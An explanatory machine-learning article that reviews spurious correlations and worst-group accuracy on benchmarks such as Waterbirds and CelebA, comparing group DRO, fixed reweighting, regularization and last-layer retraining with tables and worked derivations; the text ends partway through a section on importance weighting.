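# What Group Reweighting and Last-Layer Retraining Reveal About Unused Core Features

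## Proxy features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, but the labels do not specify which property of an example they describe. If a property that is easier to learn accompanies the label in most of the training data, the network often comes to depend on it and then fails on inputs where the property and the label don't match. Researchers call the link between that property and the label a spurious correlation. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions that networks meant to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

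Group reweighting and last-layer retraining can each repair a network and help diagnose what went wrong. Group reweighting trains the network with extra weight on the rare examples where the easy property and the label disagree. Last-layer retraining refits only the final layer, which turns the network's internal description of an input into a decision. If last-layer retraining fixes the problem, the network had probably already learned the intended property but made too little use of it. If it doesn't, the network may not have learned the property.

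### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

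The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that the task is meant to depend on. The background is a proxy feature (most papers say "spurious feature"), which usually agrees with the label in training but is not what the task is about. All examples that share a label and a proxy value form a group. A minority group is one that is rare in training and in which the proxy and label disagree. Waterbirds has four groups, two of them minority groups. The counts below follow *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and are for a network trained on these images in the ordinary way.

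| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

The ordinary way, or standard training, is what the papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples,

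$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label $y_i$ of the input $x_i$ a low probability. Every image counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land supply about one term in 86. A classifier that used the background and nothing else would be right on 4,555 of the training images and wrong on the other 240, which are exactly the two minority groups.

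A failure of that kind barely lowers average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the table, it is 72.6%, while the average is 97.3%. That average weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Landbirds in the test set are split evenly between land and water backgrounds, as are waterbirds, so that there are enough rare cases to measure. Without the weighting, average accuracy on the test images is about 86%. Group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, gets 91.4% on the worst group, so the minority images are not simply too hard.

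### The representation and the last layer

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write a classifier of this sort as h ∘ e, a feature extractor e followed by a last layer h. The feature extractor is every layer before the last, and it turns an input x into a vector of numbers z = e(x), called the representation. The last layer computes one score per class, each a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, the image network used in most Waterbirds experiments, z has 2,048 entries. Researchers usually start from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so z contains plenty of visual information before training on Waterbirds begins.

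Suppose z had only two entries, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Let the score be a × bird + b × background, with a positive score meaning "waterbird". On the 4,555 images where bird and background agree, any positive a and b give the right answer. For a waterbird on land, the score is a − b, which is positive only if a is larger than b. The representation encodes the bird type perfectly, but the classifier can still fail if its two weights are badly chosen.

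Real networks are perhaps only slightly more complicated in this respect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Three more benchmarks

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the proxy feature is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

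MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The proxy is a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence. Crowdworkers often used negation words to write the contradictions. The rarest group is entailment with a negation word, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

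CivilComments, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), has about 450,000 online comments to classify as toxic or not. The proxy is the mention of eight demographic identities, and pairing each identity with each label gives 16 overlapping groups. Many papers merge the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which leaves four groups. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, which make up 12,731 of the 269,038 training comments.

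Liu and colleagues ran standard training on all four, using the 16-group version of CivilComments.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | Waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | Blond men |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | Neutral pairs with a negation |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | Worst of the 16 groups |

Rarity alone does not explain these numbers. Blond women in CelebA have the same uncommon label as blond men, yet the network classifies 89.1% of them correctly. In MultiNLI, accuracy is 80.4% on the rarest group, entailments with a negation. It is lower, at 77.0%, on contradictions without a negation, which make up more than a quarter of the training set but lack the word that tends to signal their label.

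The proxies also differ in how well they predict the label. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives a good guess for both labels. In CelebA, 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond, according to figures from Hill and colleagues, so a classifier that used only gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond". In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. In these two datasets, gender and identity change the probability of each label but are not enough to determine it, and the rarity of one label makes the problem harder.

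The Waterbirds baseline differs between papers, although they all call it ERM. Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% for a network trained until it classified every training image correctly, and 63.7% after tuning the training length and the penalty on large weights. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports 66.4%, Izmailov and colleagues 68.8%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. A new method that scored 78% would be 18 points above the lowest of these baselines but only about 3 above the highest, so a gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

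### Missing, outweighed or memorized

A network may misclassify a gull in a bamboo forest because its representation contains nothing usable about the bird. On this explanation, the background was easier to learn and was enough to classify most training images, so the network never formed the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues find a similar view in much of the earlier literature, where researchers blamed poor representations and concluded that the whole network needed more careful training.

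Alternatively, the network's features may represent the bird, but the background outweighs it, as when b is larger than a in the two-number example. Kirichenko and colleagues hold this view.

A large network can also memorize the 56 waterbirds on land, fitting each by whatever distinguishes its photograph, and still use the background to classify everything else. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use "memorization" to describe models that fit the minority training examples perfectly with patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

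Memorization appears as a gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. A network that only followed the background would misclassify waterbirds on land in both training and testing, but the network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had correctly classified all 56 training examples of that group. Perfect training accuracy can completely hide a failure on new images, so Bayat and colleagues make accuracy on held-out minority examples the deciding observation.

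*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorization inside a ResNet-50. Switching off the one, two or three channels (small units of the network) to which a group's loss was most sensitive changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points on the majority groups and by as much as 11.96 on the minority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if these channels fit particular training images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a related sign of memorization, that flipping the prediction on a minority example requires removing fewer neurons than on a majority example.

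But the effect is modest. A shift of 11.96 points amounts to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. You and colleagues' network classified only 47.8% of that group correctly in training, against 35.7% in testing, so most of the error did not come from memorization.

A gap between training and test accuracy does not show whether the representation encodes the bird. To test this, one can freeze the feature extractor and fit a new linear classifier to its output, using held-out images in which the background does not predict the label. If this classifier recognizes birds in new images, the core feature is decodable and the old last layer underused it. Otherwise, the feature is missing or is present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. A cruder test is to show the original network each bird on a plain grey background, so that no scenery can outweigh it, but the grey is still an input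 and could shift the score in either direction.

These explanations can be true at the same time. A network might represent the bird well but memorize the few training images whose background doesn't match the bird, and so fit the training data without giving the bird more weight.

### Perfect and imperfect proxies

How much the training data can discourage reliance on a proxy depends on whether the proxy ever fails. In Waterbirds, the background mismatches the bird in 240 training images. A classifier that used only the background could do no better than give each label its frequency on that background, which is 98.4% for landbirds on land and 85.2% for waterbirds on water. Its average loss, using the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, would be about 0.17, with nearly three quarters of that coming from the 240 exceptions. A classifier that used the bird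 could push the loss close to zero, so when a proxy is imperfect, standard training still favors learning the core feature, though only weakly.

Memorization can remove the training pressure to use a core feature. Bayat and colleagues show this with a small artificial problem whose inputs contain a core feature, a proxy that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and, optionally, random noise unique to each example. The proxy is scaled up fivefold so that the model learns it faster. Without the noise, the model first learns the proxy and fits the majority, which leaves loss only on the minority examples, where the proxy disagrees with the label. Reducing that loss requires the core feature, so the model learns it and classifies new minority examples correctly too. With the noise, the model fits the minority examples by memorizing their individual noise, and the training loss goes to zero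 without pushing the model to use the core feature. They prove a version of this for linear models in the limit of large samples. However, the core feature in their problem is supplied directly in the input, so the result concerns how much weight a model gives to an available feature. It leaves open whether a deep network would have formed the feature at all.

When a proxy agrees with the label on every training example, there are no exceptions to memorize or learn from. "Waterbird" and "water in the background" then pick out the same training images, so either rule can bring the loss to zero, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Which rule the network follows depends on which it learns more easily and on its earlier training.

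Kirichenko and colleagues ran standard training on versions of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the label at different rates. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% at 50% agreement, 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%. The few images at 95% whose background doesn't match the label evidently raise worst-group accuracy considerably. The 38.4% measures only the network's answers, however, and a network can answer based on the background while its representation still contains information about the bird.

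## Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Earlier researchers had mostly used it with models that could not fit all their training data. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large classifiers that could, and found that it often fails unless something stops them from fitting the data perfectly.

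### The objective

Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g. $L_g$ is the average loss within one group, the maximum picks out the group where that average is highest, and training adjusts θ to bring it down. This requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to record the background of each Waterbirds image as well as the bird. The finished network doesn't need group labels.

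Group distributionally robust optimization is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which takes a set of possible test distributions and minimizes the loss on the worst of them. If the set is too broad, the model is trained for distributions that will never occur. Sagawa and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of the known groups, in which the groups may appear in any proportions but the images within each group stay like those in training.

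The worst mixture is always a single group, unless several groups tie for worst. A mixture with group proportions $q_1, \dots, q_m$ has loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, which is a weighted average of the group losses. This average can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals the largest only when all the weight is on the worst group or groups. The same holds for error rates. In Sagawa and colleagues' slides, a standard network misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land, 21% of landbirds on water, 5% of waterbirds on water and 0.4% of landbirds on land. Its error would be about 17% on a test set with equal parts of each. The highest possible error is 40%, on a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land.

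A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low average loss however the proportions of the groups change, but not if the examples within a group change, for example if a gull appears in a desert.

Taking a maximum also assumes that losses in different groups are comparable. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Its loss will stay the highest whatever the model does, so group DRO will allow large losses in other groups in exchange for small improvements in this one. They suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum, such as the lowest loss the same kind of model reaches when trained on that group alone.

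The groups in group DRO don't have to involve a proxy feature, and what the method protects against depends entirely on how the groups are defined. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by how hard a language model currently finds them. With one version of its method, which gives more training to persistently hard groups, the rate at which at least one of eight attempts succeeds rose by up to 13%.

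### The algorithm

To minimize the worst-group loss, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and shifts the weights gradually. A more obvious method is to train only on the worst group at each step, but that group has to be estimated from a small batch of examples, so the estimate can jump from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability with an earlier algorithm of this sort.

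1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where ℓ is the loss on that example and $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters by a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

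In practice, each batch contains several groups, and all their weights change in the same step. Suppose the four weights start out equal and a batch gives the invented losses below. Let $\eta_q$ be 0.1, the value that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used for group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after ten updates with the same losses |
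|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.235 | 0.115 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 1.083 | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 1.174 | 0.273 | 0.514 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.240 | 0.140 |

The four factors add up to 4.297, and each new weight is the factor divided by that sum. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss

$$0.235\,L_1 + 0.252\,L_2 + 0.273\,L_3 + 0.240\,L_4,$$

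with the groups in the order of the table. In standard training, the corresponding weights are the groups' shares of the data: 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220. Waterbirds on land have gone from about 1% of the total weight to 27%, although most of that comes from starting with equal weights. A single update adds only two percentage points.

Because the updates are multiplicative, they compound quickly. If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have more than half of the weight after ten steps. Landbirds on water would gain a little weight at first and then lose it, since their loss of 0.8 is above the weighted average at the start but below it later. In actual training the losses change too, so as the network gets better at waterbirds on land, their loss falls and weight moves to whichever group now has a higher loss.

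The extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5%. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses aren't convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

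Noise in the group weights can still be a problem. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO improved a fine-tuned language model with 70 billion parameters but lowered the scores of three smaller ones. The paper gives two reasons: the group weights respond to each small batch without smoothing, and some weight always goes to groups that are already easy.

### With and without strong regularization

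Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training on three datasets, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the pretrained language network BERT for MultiNLI. In the default setting, they trained until the networks fit the data, which meant 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI.

They then tried two kinds of regularization. One was a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights, with λ raised from the usual 0.0001 for a ResNet-50 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI. All figures below are worst-group accuracies.

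| Setting | Dataset | Standard, training | Standard, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
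| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With default settings on CelebA, group DRO does not improve on standard training. A network whose loss is close to zero on every training example also has a loss close to zero in every group, so it nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Its errors are on new portraits, which neither objective measures. *Contextures* (2025) claims more generally that reweighting, including group DRO's changing weights, cannot improve on standard training in models with far more parameters than training examples.

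Waterbirds fits this account less well. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly with default settings, yet on Waterbirds group DRO is 17 points better on the worst group. Both networks classify every training image correctly, so they must have fitted the images in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it shows that group DRO can help without strong regularization, although it helps more with strong regularization on Waterbirds and seems to depend on it on CelebA.

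The strong penalty keeps either method from fitting every training image and narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within each group. Group DRO keeps its worst-group training accuracy high, so its worst-group test accuracy rises to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

Standard training does worse under the same penalty because the network can no longer fit every image, and errors in the smallest group barely affect the average. On Waterbirds, the network correctly classifies only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The other 36 are less than 1% of the training set, and average training accuracy is still 97.6%. Without the penalty, the network could memorize those images, and some of what it learned from them evidently helped on new ones, since worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 21.3% with the penalty.

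Early stopping has a similar effect on the image datasets. After one pass, standard training correctly classifies 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land. (In several of these short runs, test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, probably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the pass, when the network had learned very little.) Group DRO with early stopping lowers average test accuracy by between about half a point and three points compared with standard training.

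On MultiNLI, early stopping improved group DRO, but regularization penalties did not. When Sagawa and colleagues tried penalties from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Stopping after three passes instead of twenty raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% with group DRO, but only from 65.7% to 66.0% with standard training. So some form of regularization helps group DRO on all three datasets.

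Standard training may not have to do so badly when regularized. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty, batch size and other settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their best standard network on CelebA used the same penalty as in the table, λ = 0.1, but a learning rate ten times as high. It reached 79.7% on the worst group, compared with 37.8% for Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 85.5%. Group DRO's advantage over these stronger baselines was 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA and 10.4 on MultiNLI. Much, but not all, of the original gap on the image datasets therefore came from how Sagawa and colleagues tuned standard training.

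### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups carry over to new images less well than large ones. In the penalized group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Equal training losses would thus lead to unequal test losses, and Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss:

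$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

The term is a rough estimate of how much worse the model will do on new data from the group. Its form comes from theoretical bounds on that difference, which typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Researchers choose the constant C by trying several values on validation data.

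On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. The added term is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land count as the worse group until their training loss is 0.23 below that of landbirds on land, so the network fits them more closely than it otherwise would. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting the error rate by more than a third, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the correction was too large, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

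On CelebA, the gain was only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so for the same C its added term is about a fifth as large as the term for waterbirds on land. With the penalty already applied, the drop from training to test accuracy also varied less between groups.

The adjustment would have no effect in standard training, since adding a constant to an average loss doesn't change which parameters minimize it. It matters in group DRO because it changes which group has the highest adjusted loss. In Słowik and Bottou's terms, it is one of the constants that determine how group losses compare. C controls how strongly training favors small groups, and here it was chosen using validation accuracy on the worst group.

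### Fixed weights

If equal starting weights account for most of the change in the worked example, a simpler method that gives each group a fixed weight might do as well. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's frequency. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by sampling every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method. For group DRO, they also tuned the size adjustment, at one penalty strength per image dataset. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

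| Dataset | Standard training | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieve more than 85% of group DRO's gain. Idrissi and colleagues found an even smaller difference on Waterbirds, where fixed weights reached 87.6% and group DRO reached 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across group DRO runs. Group DRO did better than fixed weights on CelebA (86.9% against 84.3%) and slightly worse on CivilComments (69.9% against 72.0%).

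Idrissi and colleagues' 87.1% on Waterbirds is also well below the original 91.4%. Seo and Han (2024) got 88.0% when they reran group DRO on the same dataset in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*. Many comparisons still rely on the original figures. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, takes its group DRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA from Sagawa and colleagues without retraining.

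The two methods clearly differ on MultiNLI. Fixed weights do slightly worse than standard training, and group DRO does 13 points better than fixed weights. Idrissi and colleagues also find that group DRO does better, with 78.0% against 69.6% for fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues think that fixed weights emphasize the rarest group too much, to the detriment of the others. With equal sampling, each entailment example with a negation word is drawn 44 times as often as each one without. Yet the rarest group in MultiNLI, as noted earlier, isn't the hardest. Inverse-frequency weights depend only on a group's size, while group DRO bases each group's weight on that group's loss and stops increasing it once the network handles the group well.

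Idrissi and colleagues offer a related conjecture. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway to do well on the rest. Balancing the groups removes the link between negation and contradiction but uses the common pairs much less, which may do more harm than good when the proxy is so mild. Group DRO can arrive at an intermediate weighting.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, give a statistical reason why inverse-frequency weights tend to be too large for small groups. The weights would be right with unlimited data. With few examples, a heavily weighted group makes the model depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. For a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average level, they derive the best share of the total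 weight for the minority group:

$$p^{*}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}+k\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+k},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}.$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the group's shares of the training and test data, $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups. If a minority group makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data, inverse-frequency weighting would give it half of the total weight. With $d = 50$ and $\sigma^2 = \Delta = 1$, the formula gives it 27% when $n = 1{,}000$ and 49.5% when $n = 100{,}000$.

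This seems to conflict with the size adjustment, which pushes a network to fit small groups more closely because they have few examples. But Holstege and colleagues start from weights that already favor small groups in proportion to their rarity, and their test measures average loss. Sagawa and colleagues start from equal training losses and aim for good performance on the worst group. The strong penalty in their networks also limits how much the networks memorize 56 images when those images get extra weight.

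### Could any fixed weights do the same?

Inverse frequencies may simply be the wrong weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, there are always fixed weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. But finding those weights amounts to solving the group DRO problem.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss also minimizes the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a single parameter. The lowest possible worst-case loss in their example is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. The following numbers give another example.

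| Parameter | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Group DRO's objective is lowest at θ*. If point 1 has weight w and point 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w at θ₁, w at θ₂ and 0.6 at θ*. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so for any weights, θ₁ or θ₂ has a lower weighted loss than θ*. This couldn't happen with convex losses, because halfway between θ₁ and θ₂ both losses would be at most 0.5, and group DRO would prefer that point to θ*.

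Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters for real networks. They prove that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point of some fixed weighting of the groups, a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. The counterexample works because that stationary point is a peak of the weighted loss. They argue that training a large network rarely leads to such peaks, because the loss around the network's parameters is mostly flat and curves upward in a few directions.

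They also observe that algorithms which alternate between updating weights and parameters, as group DRO's does, wouldn't find such a solution. These algorithms take gradient steps downhill on a weighted loss, which would lead away from a peak. So the counterexample shows that the two objectives differ, but not that the algorithm can beat every choice of fixed weights. On this view, group DRO succeeds on MultiNLI because it finds better weights than the inverse frequencies, and well-chosen fixed weights might also reach 78% there.

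### Imprecise groups and very small ones

In these comparisons, the groups match the proxy exactly. Sagawa and colleagues also trained on CelebA without using gender to define the groups. They instead used hair color, lipstick, which is related to gender, and four other attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. Approximate group labels thus kept most of the benefit, at least when one of the attributes was closely related to the proxy.

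Very small groups are harder for group DRO. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built datasets with 800 training images, only 8 in each minority group, and 2 validation images for each of those groups. They first trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18 without pretraining, in the standard way and then continued with group DRO.

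The results varied widely. In a task about the brightness of a square, with the background's brightness as the proxy, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3%. In a task about smiling, with a watermark as the proxy, it rose from 1.0% to 42.7% in a version with one minority group but fell from 7.3% to 4.8% in a version with two. In a task about blond hair, with gender as the proxy, it improved by at most 2.4 percentage points. With two validation images per minority group, choosing when to stop training is close to guesswork, so these results probably reflect poor tuning as well as the shortage of training examples.

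### Changed features or changed weights

All of these experiments measure a network's predictions, not its representation. Group DRO updates every layer, as Delzer and Bender point out. The rise in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% may therefore come from the feature extractor, the last layer or both.

Seo and Han's results show that a network may need to change very little. They took networks from standard training and multiplied each class's score by a constant chosen using validation data with group labels. With two classes, this only moves the threshold between the two answers. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%, about 90% of the way to the 88.4% they got with group DRO. Only 15% of the portraits show blond hair, so a standard network predicts "blond" too rarely, and lowering the threshold for that answer corrects much of the problem without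 any new features.

On Waterbirds, moving the threshold helped less, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%, compared with 88.0% for group DRO. But Seo and Han also clustered images by their representations and chose separate constants for each cluster. That brought the standard network to 89.3% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA without retraining. Matching group DRO's accuracy therefore doesn't require a new representation. Group DRO may still have produced one, and fitting new last layers to the frozen features of both networks would help show whether it did.

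## Why upweighting needs regularization

Upweighting a group means multiplying the loss of its examples or sampling them more often. The group DRO results on CelebA suggest that this may achieve little unless regularization keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

Statisticians have long used weights to correct for differences between training and test data. The standard choice, described by Kimura and Hino (2024) in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, is the importance weight, which is an example's probability in the test data divided by its probability in the training data. These weights make the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The benefit is clearest when the model is too simple for the data. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear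 model fitted to data from a curve, where the line has to miss some points and the weights determine which ones. A large network can fit all the points, so there may be no errors for the weights to redistribute.

### Margins and a two-point example

Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) for an input whose label y is +1 or −1. The signed score y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right. Doubling the parameters of a linear classifier doubles every signed score without moving the boundary, so theorists divide the signed scores by the length of the parameter vector. The classifier's margin is the smallest of these normalized scores over all training examples. For a linear score without a constant term, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example.

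The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, which gets close to zero but never reaches it. Once a linear boundary separates the two classes, larger parameters always lower the loss, so gradient descent, which moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, keeps increasing them. An example with a signed score of 10 has less than a hundredth of the loss of an example with a signed score of 5. As all the scores grow, almost all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and a constant weight of 10 or 100 on the others can't make up for an exponential difference. Byrd and Lipton build on a proof by Soudry and colleagues that the boundary of a linear classifier trained this way approaches the one with the largest possible margin. That boundary depends on the positions of the training examples but not on their weights,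 as long as the weights are positive.

Two points on a line are enough to show the effect. Let the point at x = +1 have label + and weight 10, and the point at x = −1 have label − and weight 1. With the score ax + b, the boundary lies at −b/a. Training minimizes

$$10\log\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(a-b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

Write $m_1=a+b$ and $m_2=a-b$ for the two signed scores. Since $a^2+b^2=(m_1^2+m_2^2)/2$, the problem splits into one equation for each point:

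$$\frac{10}{1+e^{m_1}}=\frac{\lambda m_1}{2},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{m_2}}=\frac{\lambda m_2}{2}.$$

The boundary is at $-(m_1-m_2)/(m_1+m_2)$.

| Penalty λ | Signed score, weight 10 | Signed score, weight 1 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.67 | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 2.13 | −0.30 |
| 0.001 | 7.84 | 5.83 | −0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 14.16 | 12.02 | −0.08 |

With equal weights, the boundary would be at 0 for every λ. The weight of 10 moves it away from the heavier point, but by less as the penalty shrinks. The difference between the signed scores never exceeds ln 10, about 2.3, while their sum grows without limit, so the boundary tends to 0. Convergence is so slow that λ would have to be about $10^{-51}$ to bring the boundary to −0.01.

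Early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty. Without a penalty, gradient descent from a = b = 0 with step size 0.01 puts the boundary near −0.29 after 1,000 steps and near −0.07 after 100 million steps.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They tried 17 relative weights for the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no clear effect on that number.

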